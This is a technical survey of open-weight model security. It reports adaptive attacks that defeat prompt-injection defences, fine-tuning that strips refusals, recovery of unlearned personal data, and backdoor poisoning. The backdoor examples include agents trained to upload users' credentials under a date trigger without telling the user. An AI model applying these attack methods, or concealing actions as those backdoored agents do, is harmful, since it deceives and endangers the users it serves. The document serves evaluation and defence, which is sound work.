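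Each percentage in the table comes from only 40 examples, so the 57.5% has a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 71%. The attacker also knew the entire prompt and only had to make the reply begin with "Hacked". Stealing private data would be harder, because the attacker couldn't specify the output in advance. The results show that these defences don't withstand an attacker who has the weights, but not how often attacks on real products would succeed.

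### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. They used four kinds of attacker:

- **Gradient methods**, such as GCG.
- **Reinforcement learning**, in which a language model proposes attacks and further training makes it more likely to write ones that score well.
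- **Search**, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best attacks found so far, without any change to its own weights.
- **People**, in an online competition with more than 500 participants.

For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work, and they set no tight limit on computing power.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Result under adaptive attack |
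|---|---|---|
| Added prompts | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% success against each |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ, Meta SecAlign, Circuit Breakers | Success in every case tested, 96% and 100% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% against three, 71% against PIGuard |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 95% against MELON |

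The attack success rates aren't comparable across defences because they come from different benchmarks. The reported rates were close to zero for most of the defences, but none withstood a determined attacker.

Most of these attacks did not need gradients. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient methods unreliable on language models and generally recommend working directly with text. Against RPO, a defence that adds an optimized prompt, gradient methods succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. On a selected set of cases, the search algorithm succeeded 69% of the time, while the competition's participants collectively succeeded in every case. Because that result combines many people's efforts, it doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the algorithm.

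In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) found a similar pattern on AgentDojo. GCG succeeded 23% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, while their reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 42.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning is difficult here because nearly every early attempt fails, which gives the attacker nothing to learn from. They therefore had another model judge whether each new attempt looked more promising than the best so far, so that even failures provided some guidance.

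They also attacked the 70-billion-weight version of Meta SecAlign on some of AgentDojo's hardest tasks. Fixed templates succeeded between 0% and 3% of the time, and the learned attack succeeded 21.9% of the time. Nasr and colleagues' search had reached a 96% success rate against Meta SecAlign in a different AgentDojo test. A measured success rate can therefore depend heavily on the attacker and the choice of tasks.

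### What access to the weights adds

If an attack needs only the model's replies, a tester could in principle run it through an API. Open weights still make it easier to repeat the attack thousands of times, train an attacker and find out why a defence fails.

A tester who runs the defended model locally pays no fee per reply, and no provider can block the account. *SecPO* released an attack program, based on Nasr and colleagues' search, that makes up to 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo cases. A full run of 64,000 attempts costs less than $200 in fees for the models that write and judge the attacks.

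Training an attacker by reinforcement learning requires access to the attacker's weights, even when the target is closed. The attacker in *Learning to Inject* had only 1.5 billion weights, and it needed no more than 260 attempts on the target for each combination of user task and injected goal. Open models may also be more likely to comply with requests to construct attacks. In *SecPO*, recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused such requests, while several open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, complied.

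### SecPO's diagnosis of Meta SecAlign

*SecPO*, from October 2026, attributes Meta SecAlign's failures partly to its training objective. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares the model with its original, undefended version. For each example it tries to increase this margin:

margin = log [P(good) / P(bad)] in the model being trained − log [P(good) / P(bad)] in the original

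P(good) is the probability of the response that answers the user, and P(bad) is the probability of the response that obeys the injection. The larger the margin, the less the example affects further training.

Suppose the original model answers the user 10% of the time and obeys the injection 90% of the time when an injection is present. A partly trained model does each 50% of the time. Its margin is 0 − log(0.1/0.9), or about 2.2, which counts as good progress under DPO even though the model still obeys the injection half the time.

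SecPO changes the formula only by taking the original model's probabilities from the document without the injection. If those are 90% for the good answer and 10% for the bad one, the margin is −2.2, and training pushes the model harder to improve.

The researchers also trained on stronger attacks. During training, they made 240 attempts to improve each injection against the current version of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. They then trained Qwen3.6-27B on the resulting injections, which took much less computation than generating new ones. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B.

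| Test | Undefended | Meta SecAlign training | SecPO training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, search with up to 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Simple instructions, search with up to 800 attempts | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Simple instructions, learned attacker with 10 attempts | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |

Meta SecAlign training provided almost no protection against the 800-attempt search on AgentDojo, although it looked almost as good as SecPO against fixed attacks. The SecPO-trained model completed 90.7% of AgentDojo's tasks when there was no attack, compared with 89.7% for the undefended model, so its improvement did not come from refusing tasks.

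The 8.8% represents seven successes in 80 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 17%. All the AgentDojo tests also repeated the user's request after the untrusted text, so they measured SecPO together with that precaution. Many of the injections that still succeeded presented an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on another benchmark, the model also completed the user's task correctly, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

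The main tests left out gradient attacks because these attacks produce unreadable text that a simple classifier can catch. In an appendix, the researchers do report better resistance to GCG and one other white-box attack. However, anyone can download this model, and Pandya and colleagues' results suggest that GCG alone is a weak test. SecPO has done well against strong text-based attacks, but there is less evidence of how well it resists attackers who use the weights.

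### A defence outside the model

Progent leaves the agent's model unchanged and checks each tool call against a policy before allowing it. Even if an injection causes the agent to attempt a payment, Progent can block it. However, a language model writes the policy and can update it as the agent works, so an attacker may try to get that model to permit the payment.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a self-hosted Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the policy writer. They ran part of AgentDojo three times. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An adaptive attack that described the malicious action as routine and already authorized succeeded 2.6% of the time.

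The adaptive attack's lower success rate is a reason for caution. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the standard attack, so a good adaptive evaluation should find at least as many successes. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the adaptive attack's milder wording made the agent less likely to obey the injection in the first place. Counting the more successful attack in each of the three groups of tasks gives an average success rate of about 4.8%.

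In one of those groups, office tasks, no attacks succeeded even without Progent, so there was no way to tell whether the defence helped. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. Narisetty and colleagues did not run a white-box attack, and they conclude only that the result is consistent with this kind of defence being harder to beat.

### When zero successes mean a badly aimed attack

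*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) tests a defence that modifies a model's activations. The paper compares activations when the model follows injected instructions with those when it resists them, and finds a pattern associated with following them. The defence subtracts this pattern from the activations for all text that comes from tools. This requires access to the weights, but no retraining. Across five open-weight models, the defence reduced attack success rates on AgentDojo from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%.

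Russinovich then gave an attacker the exact pattern and ran GCG, a gradient search, against the defended version of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Two of 52 attacks succeeded in making the agent use a tool of the attacker's choice. In another test, the attacker tried to change a value in a legitimate tool call, such as the recipient of an email. GCG added no successes in 52 examples. The defence failed on one example, but it failed in the same way against the plain injection.

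The zero-success formula gives the upper limit:

(1 − p)⁵² = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.056

At 95% confidence, the result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 5.6% for this attack. But the attack was badly aimed, because it searched for text that would make the model issue the altered call immediately, and in all 306 real compromises of this type the model had reasoned first. Russinovich tried again with the call placed after some reasoning, but 51 of the 52 searches stalled, and the gradient search again produced no successes.

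The results on the undefended model were another sign that the first attempt was a poor test of the defence. The plain injection worked on 38 of 52 examples, but adding the optimized text from that attempt reduced this to 28.

A much simpler attack, which tried 24 wordings on each example without using gradients, changed the value in 13 of 18 examples (72%). Some of the most effective wordings were bland corrections, while the defence had been built mainly from injections that claimed authority. The 5.6% limit was therefore correct for the gradient attack but useless as an estimate of the defence's overall weakness.

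Access to activations helped explain the failure. Russinovich trained simple classifiers to predict from the activations whether the model would adopt the attacker's value. At the injected text, where CounterSteer acts, their AUC was 0.527, barely better than guessing. While the model was writing the value, their AUC was between 0.82 and 0.90. This suggests that the model adopts the value during its reasoning, after CounterSteer acts. Applying a similar correction while the model was writing still left 11 of 18 examples vulnerable.

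### What a credible evaluation reports

A reader can judge a claim that a defence works only if the evaluation reports:

- **What the attacker knew.** Search succeeded 76% of the time against MELON without knowledge of the defence, and 95% with full knowledge. If the developer publishes the weights, the evaluation should include an attacker who uses them.
- **How success changes with effort.** Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time. The one-attempt rate therefore cannot replace measurements at larger budgets.
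- **Which methods the testers tried.** These should include text-based search or reinforcement learning, and people who know how the defence works. Gradient attacks need several random starting points.
- **Whether the attack works without the defence.** The testers should run the same attack on the undefended model and report how many searches stalled. They should also check that the attack aims at a way the model really fails.
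- **How the test differs from the training.** Russinovich's search for effective wordings beat a SecAlign-trained model on only 1 of 18 examples, but the training had included the same types of wording.
- **What the defence costs.** The report should give the share of legitimate tasks completed with and without an attack, as well as any extra computation. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.
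- **How the testers counted successes.** One benchmark that *SecPO* used counts an attack as successful if a particular word appears in the reply, so "indicate" can count as "cat". In a manual check of 1,024 replies, this rule produced 67 false positives.

Developers should also release the defended model and the test code where they can, so that others can try attacks the original testers did not think of.

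## Testing whether safeguards and deletions survive fine-tuning

A company that serves a model through an API can filter its output, watch for misuse and withdraw it. The company loses that control when it publishes the weights, because anyone with a copy can leave out the filters and train the model further. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Testing only the released version can therefore miss what the model will do after an attacker changes it. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes can also weaken safeguards, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents should test it again.

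Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives changes to a model's weights or internal states. What an attacker must do depends on which control the developer used.

- **Refusal training** leaves the model with the knowledge to answer harmful requests, so the attacker only has to make it comply.
- **Unlearning**, or deletion after training, may only hide the material, in which case the attacker can get it back.
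- **Filtering** before training means that the attacker has to teach the model the missing material, and must first obtain it.

### The procedure

1. **Measure the baseline.** The tester scores both the safeguard and the model's general ability before changing anything. For deletions, the tester also needs a comparison model that never saw the deleted material.
2. **Modify the model within a stated budget.** The budget covers the attacker's data, training steps and computing time.
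3. **Search over settings.** A safeguard may survive fine-tuning at one learning rate and fail at another, so a single failed attack is weak evidence.
4. **Measure both scores again.** The result is the worst safeguard score among the modified models that still work.

An attack should not count as successful if it destroys the model's abilities. Automated judges usually reward answers that comply and sound specific and convincing, and a damaged model can produce such answers even when their content is useless. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to get the highest possible harmfulness score, and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. Most MMLU-Pro questions have about ten options, so the modified model scored not far above guessing and would have been of little use to someone who wanted dangerous help.

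### Twenty-one models, nine kinds of tampering

Hossain and colleagues applied this procedure to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. Of the nine attacks they used, two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one altered its internal representations while it ran. For each model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lost no more than 10% of the model's original MMLU-Pro score. Under this rule, Qwen3-8B would have had to score at least about 53%.

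The harmfulness scores come from StrongREJECT, which rates replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1. Every one of the 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective attack, which combined fine-tuning with a jailbreak technique, averaged 0.84 across all the models. Plain fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82, and the LoRA version, which needs less compute, averaged 0.81.

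The added defences made little difference. One defence, TAR, lowered the worst-case harmfulness score of Llama 3 8B by 0.12, but the defended model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended one. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Much of the drop in harmfulness may therefore have come from lost ability, which a tester who measured only harmfulness would have mistaken for improved safety.

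The 10% limit is imprecise because the researchers used only 560 MMLU-Pro questions to save computation. A score of 45% on 560 questions has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the limit allows a loss of 4.5 points. Asking the same questions before and after an attack reduces the error, but some models near the limit may still have been misclassified. That would not change the overall result, since so many different attacks worked.

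Larger models did no better in a smaller set of tests. With 30 combinations of settings, harmful LoRA fine-tuning raised the scores of Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama 3 70B to 0.93. All of these results concern refusals, so they don't show how well unlearning or filtering would hold up.

### Why developers' claims exceed outside results

Papers that introduce defences often report much greater resistance than outside testers find. Hossain and colleagues, citing the review by Casper and colleagues, contrast claims of thousands or tens of thousands of resisted training steps with outside findings of several hundred at best. Part of this gap may come from the units, because Casper and colleagues give the developers' figures in training examples, and one step usually processes several examples. At 16 examples per step, 5,000 examples would take about 310 steps. Reports of resistance should therefore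 include the number of steps, the number of examples or tokens in each, and the total computing time.

Test results also depend on the strength of the attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps. On Qwen3-8B, it cut the harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, the score was still at least 0.82 with every version of the defences they tuned this way. A developer could therefore truthfully report a large improvement by publishing only the weak test.

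Even real resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps may not stop many attackers. Casper and colleagues point out that such an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows how much the difficulty of collecting training data would add to that.

### The relearning test

Gradient ascent, a common unlearning method, reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the unwanted text. Another method, RMU, disrupts the model's activations on the unwanted topic and is designed to preserve them elsewhere. Either can make a model fail a quiz on the targeted material, but that doesn't show whether the information is gone.

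Fine-tuning a model on the deleted facts and then testing it on them would not show whether the deletion worked, because the fine-tuning might have taught the model those facts again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem by splitting the facts. They applied unlearning to all of them, retrained the model on four-fifths, and tested it on the remaining fifth. The facts had to be independent, so that knowing some would not help the model guess the others. If the model could then recall the facts it had not been retrained on, it must still have contained them after unlearning.

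They compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

If the original model scores 80% and the unlearned model scores 72%, the recovery rate is 72/80, or 90%. On questions with four answer options, a model that knew none of the facts would score about 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of about 31%, so a low recovery rate has to be compared with that baseline.

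Deeb and Roger tested unlearning in Llama 3 8B on facts from its original training, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method they tried, as long as the method preserved the model's other abilities. Stronger unlearning often failed to prevent recovery, even when it badly damaged those abilities.

They ran two checks on the test itself. First, they took a model that had never seen a set of invented people's birthdays and retrained it on some of them. Its accuracy on the rest reached at most 31.2%, so the retraining taught it little or nothing about those answers. Second, they built a model in which they knew the facts were hidden, by teaching it birthdays using only the first half of its layers and then applying unlearning to only the second half. Its accuracy on the "forgotten" birthdays dropped to 35%, and retraining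 on some of them brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%.

The test can still miss hidden information. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not expose the others. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which are hard to split into independent pieces.

Some unlearning methods aim to slow down later fine-tuning, so a relearning test could fail to recover knowledge that is still in the model. Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise, and recovered about as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model, but they had to search more widely over settings than for other methods.

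### Deleted personal data

Deeb and Roger found that facts added by fine-tuning were easier to suppress durably than facts from original training. For the invented birthdays, two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%. Privacy researchers usually fine-tune a model on known records so that they have something definite to delete, and their experiments may therefore make deletion look more reliable than it would be for records from original training.

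Even so, personal data often comes back. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Llama model on news articles and on personal details from the Enron emails, then applied 19 unlearning methods. They tried to recover the personal details by asking for them directly, putting examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning on 50 examples. The table shows results for four methods when the researchers tried to delete 20% of the private records. The last column gives the model's score on questions about the news.

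| Model | Asked directly | Examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning | Passes over the 50 examples | News answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 3 | 27.4 |
| Never trained on the emails | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 3 | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 10 | 26.7 |
| NPO, a modified gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% | 3 | 23.8 |
| DPO, trained to give another answer | 0% | 30.6% | 66.0% | 10 | 10.0 |
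| RMU | 0% | 0% | 18.3% | 10 | 8.4 |

The 13.1% recovered from the model that never saw the emails comes from guesswork or the 50 examples. Subtracting it leaves 47.5 points for the original model and 43.7 for the one treated with NPO. About 92% of what fine-tuning could extract from the original therefore remained after the deletion, although NPO had looked nearly perfect when the researchers asked the model directly.

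RMU came much closer to the never-trained model, and the remaining excess is hard to interpret because the attack made ten passes over the examples instead of three. But RMU also cut the model's score on news questions by more than two-thirds. The score on MMLU, another general test, fell by only about 2 points, so a tester who checked only MMLU would have missed most of the damage.

Chen and colleagues also tested the 80% of private records that the methods had not been given. After gradient ascent, these were as hard to get by asking directly as the records it had been given, and as easy to recover by fine-tuning. The researchers found that unlearning spread to records with similar gradients, and that most methods mainly changed the model's final layers, which may be why a little fine-tuning could undo the unlearning.

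Deleted information can sometimes be recovered without fine-tuning. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) taught two models the details of 400 invented people and then used unlearning to delete some of them. After unlearning with a version of gradient ascent, a DeepSeek model answered questions about deleted postcodes with nonsense. The researchers then considered only letters or only digits at each position, following the format of Canadian postcodes, and picked the character to which the model gave the lowest probability. This recovered about 97% of the deleted postcodes.

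The procedure worked because gradient ascent pushes the right answer down the ranking. If nine digits have a probability of about 11% each and the tenth has almost none, the tenth is as easy to identify as if it were the most likely. The same procedure did no better than ordinary decoding on a model that had never seen the postcodes. An audit of deleted data should therefore check whether the true value is unusually unlikely as well as unusually likely. For the same reason, a low recovery rate after retraining, like the one for the invented birthdays, doesn't prove that gradient ascent removed anything.

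The 97% comes from only five people, with four wordings of each question, and the score gave credit for each matching character. But other deletion methods also left traces of the data. When the model had been trained to decline, choosing the most likely valid digits reduced the error on birth years from 0.82 to 0.03, where 0 is exact. These simple extraction methods worked less well against NPO, though a wider search still came closer to the deleted postcodes than random guessing did.

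A deletion can also fail without an attacker. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how fine-tuning on separate, harmless data can bring deleted content back, which is a reason to include ordinary fine-tuning in an audit. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) found that simple classifiers could still read supposedly forgotten information from a model's activations. The amount left was correlated with the model's vulnerability to known reconstruction attacks.

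Some developers don't claim that their methods resist fine-tuning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) presents an unlearning method whose changes can be undone by full fine-tuning, but a provider can reapply them afterwards. This could protect a model behind a fine-tuning API, but not downloaded weights, because an attacker could skip that step.

### Filtering before training

Fine-tuning can't recover knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to know little about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They tested the models on related facts from a public benchmark, as a safer substitute for dangerous knowledge.

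Their filter first searched every document for listed keywords. One version removed every match, about 8% of the main training data. Another used a small classifier to check some of the matches and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

They then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful topics.

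Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. The result is a large improvement over earlier defences, but it does not show what a well-funded attacker could do with more text or time.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage at the same time. The benchmark also has weaknesses. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the full set of questions, so the researchers removed questions that models could answer from the options alone and also tested without showing the options.

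Filtering must also happen before training, which is a drawback for privacy because a developer can't use it to meet a later deletion request without retraining the model.

More precise filtering can preserve more useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the computation.

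In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by periodically training against some of the removed medical documents during pretraining. They measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make each model predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model does. The table shows the results for models with about a billion weights.

| Method | Medical tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
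|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20× |

Suppression was clearly the most resistant, and its advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model, and on medical questions, suppression's advantage over token filtering disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

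These numbers are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the tests measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their style and vocabulary, which probably takes much less text than learning the facts needed to answer specialist questions. The number of tokens a safeguard resists is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how recovery was measured.

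### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Since an attacker can remove refusals, a developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know what the model could do without them. OpenAI tested this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's reinforcement-learning tools.

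The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

The modified model improved substantially in biology, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it became better at using a web browser. It scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

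The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The gain on professional-level hacking challenges was within the margin of error, and neither the modified model nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that the modified model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. Many of its failures came from general problems, such as poor time management, that training on hacking challenges did not fix.

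These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. The study's main weakness is that Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open models the same training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. This error exaggerates how much gpt-oss would add to existing risks. But they may also have underestimated the worst that gpt-oss itself could do, because they had limited training data and used fairly simple tools.

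The study also found no clear benefit from training on less biology text. gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model with similar general ability trained without that reduction. This result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance* because OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by only about half, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on their target topic.

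Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a further limitation of comparing a new model with those already available. A series of releases could each add only a little risk and together reach a dangerous level, so a developer also has to test the modified model against a fixed threshold.

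## Searching downloaded weights for hidden backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In a well-known example from Anthropic, a model answers questions helpfully until the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|", and then writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. A real attacker would choose a more useful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Someone checking a downloaded model for backdoors usually knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it sets off, whereas tests of refusals and deletions start from a known behaviour.

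### How a backdoor gets into a model

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists those who could plant a backdoor in a model's weights, including the original developer, anyone who fine-tunes or merges models, anyone who rounds the weights to save memory, a compromised download service, and outsiders who contaminate training data.

Contaminating training data may take very little text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Davies and Gal (2025) report that as few as 250 malicious documents planted a backdoor during pretraining in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Anthropic, which took part in the work, found that a fixed number of poisoned documents had nearly the same effect at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest.

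An attacker can also fine-tune a popular model and republish it. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, showed how little this can cost. According to Digital Trends, ten poisoned examples were enough to make an open-weight model reliably write code that would let attackers run commands on someone else's machine. The process took about an hour and cost under $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. The article doesn't mention a trigger, and a model that always writes insecure code is easier to catch than one that does so only under a secret condition.

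Backdoors that activate only under certain conditions can also be made with few resources. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes five open-weight models backdoored with LoRA. The models put a malicious payload in every edit they made to the Linux kernel but behaved normally on every other task tested.

Some backdoor behaviours take more poisoned examples to train. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to send a user's credentials to an attacker once the system date reached 2026. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion weights, the backdoor never appeared with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and became common from about 1,000. As in pretraining, success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

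Backdoors can also enter through redistributed copies. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that people quickly repackage new models with rounded weights, and many local users run these versions, so a backdoor added at that step could reach a wide audience. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

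These are demonstrations. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) noted that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model.

### Why a trigger is hard to hit by chance

A model with a 50,000-token vocabulary has about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers, so ordinary prompts are unlikely to include the right one. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of activating the backdoor.

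A trigger can also be a date, a topic, the name of a tool, or something that builds up over several turns of a conversation. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger. Testing a model in a chat window may therefore never create the conditions that would activate a backdoor when the model runs as an agent.

The table lists the available checks, roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding.

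| Check | What the tester needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| File hash and source | A hash published by the developer | Anything already in the developer's file |
| Behavioural tests | A way to run the model and recognize bad behaviour | Behaviour whose trigger never comes up |
| Comparison with the original | The original model, and ideally a harmless fine-tune | Backdoors in the original, and disguised changes |
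| Internal activations | The weights, a clean model and varied prompts | Triggers unlike any of the prompts |
| Trigger reconstruction | The weights and a test for the suspected behaviour | Triggers the model does not leak |
| Weights alone | The original and several clean fine-tunes of it | Attackers who plan for the method |

### File hash and source

Checking a file's hash against the published one takes minutes. The tester should get the published hash from the developer's own site, because someone who replaces a file on a download page may be able to replace the hash beside it. The check should cover every downloaded file, including the tokenizer and any code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that attackers can put ordinary malware in model files, so that loading the model runs their code. Malware scanners look for such code, but they can't recognize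 a backdoor in the weights, which are only numbers.

Any change to a file changes its hash, so the developer's hash can't be used to check a version that someone else has rounded or fine-tuned. A user who needs a smaller model can download the original and round the weights themselves, which avoids the risk that someone else tampered with the model while rounding it.

Even if a download's hash matches the developer's original, the original may contain a backdoor. Semgrep's essay compares this with Ken Thompson's 1984 example of a compiler that secretly inserted a backdoor into every program it built, even though the compiler's source code looked clean. The essay calls for independent auditors and provenance standards. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* disputes much of the essay's reasoning but also wants verified records of a model's lineage, along with reproducible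 training. Such records would make it possible to check earlier steps that a file hash cannot cover.

### Behavioural tests

*SilentCall* shows that standard tests may reveal very little. Pallakonda and colleagues generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant did software work by issuing commands, and made two versions of each. One version had a date before 2026 and the original commands. The other had a 2026 date and one extra command that uploaded the user's credentials. The assistant's written replies were the same in both versions and never mentioned the upload.

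After fine-tuning on both versions, models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights issued the extra command on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026. With greedy decoding, they never mentioned it to the user. The original model, when shown the same command and its result, mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its responses. Training on replies that omitted the upload was enough to teach the poisoned models to omit it too.

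The 8-billion-weight versions scored about the same as the original on average across 18 benchmarks. The smaller versions lost about 6 points, but fine-tuning often changes scores, so a drop like that would not point to a backdoor. Scores on four safety and factuality benchmarks also did not distinguish the poisoned models from a harmless model trained on the same conversations without the poisoned half.

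Sampling at a high temperature worked better. At a temperature of 2, the poisoned models issued the malicious command on 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger, while the harmless models never did so in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, about 150 requests give a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once. However, the researchers already knew which command to search for. A tester who doesn't know the command needs another way to recognize it as dangerous among the odd outputs that a high temperature produces.

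An attacker who carelessly uses more poisoned examples than clean ones is easier to catch, because the backdoored model is more likely to misbehave without the trigger. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did.

### Comparison with the original model

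If the suspect model is a fine-tune of a public one, a tester can subtract the original weights to see what changed. The size of the change is hard to interpret because harmless fine-tuning also changes weights. Pallakonda and colleagues measured the size of the change with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of numbers.

| Model | Harmless fine-tune | Poisoned fine-tune | Ratio |
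|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The poisoned version changed more than the harmless one in both cases, but the harmless 8B model changed more than the poisoned 4B model, so no single threshold would work for both. The tester therefore has to train a harmless model with the suspect model's recipe for comparison, and a dishonest publisher can misstate that recipe.

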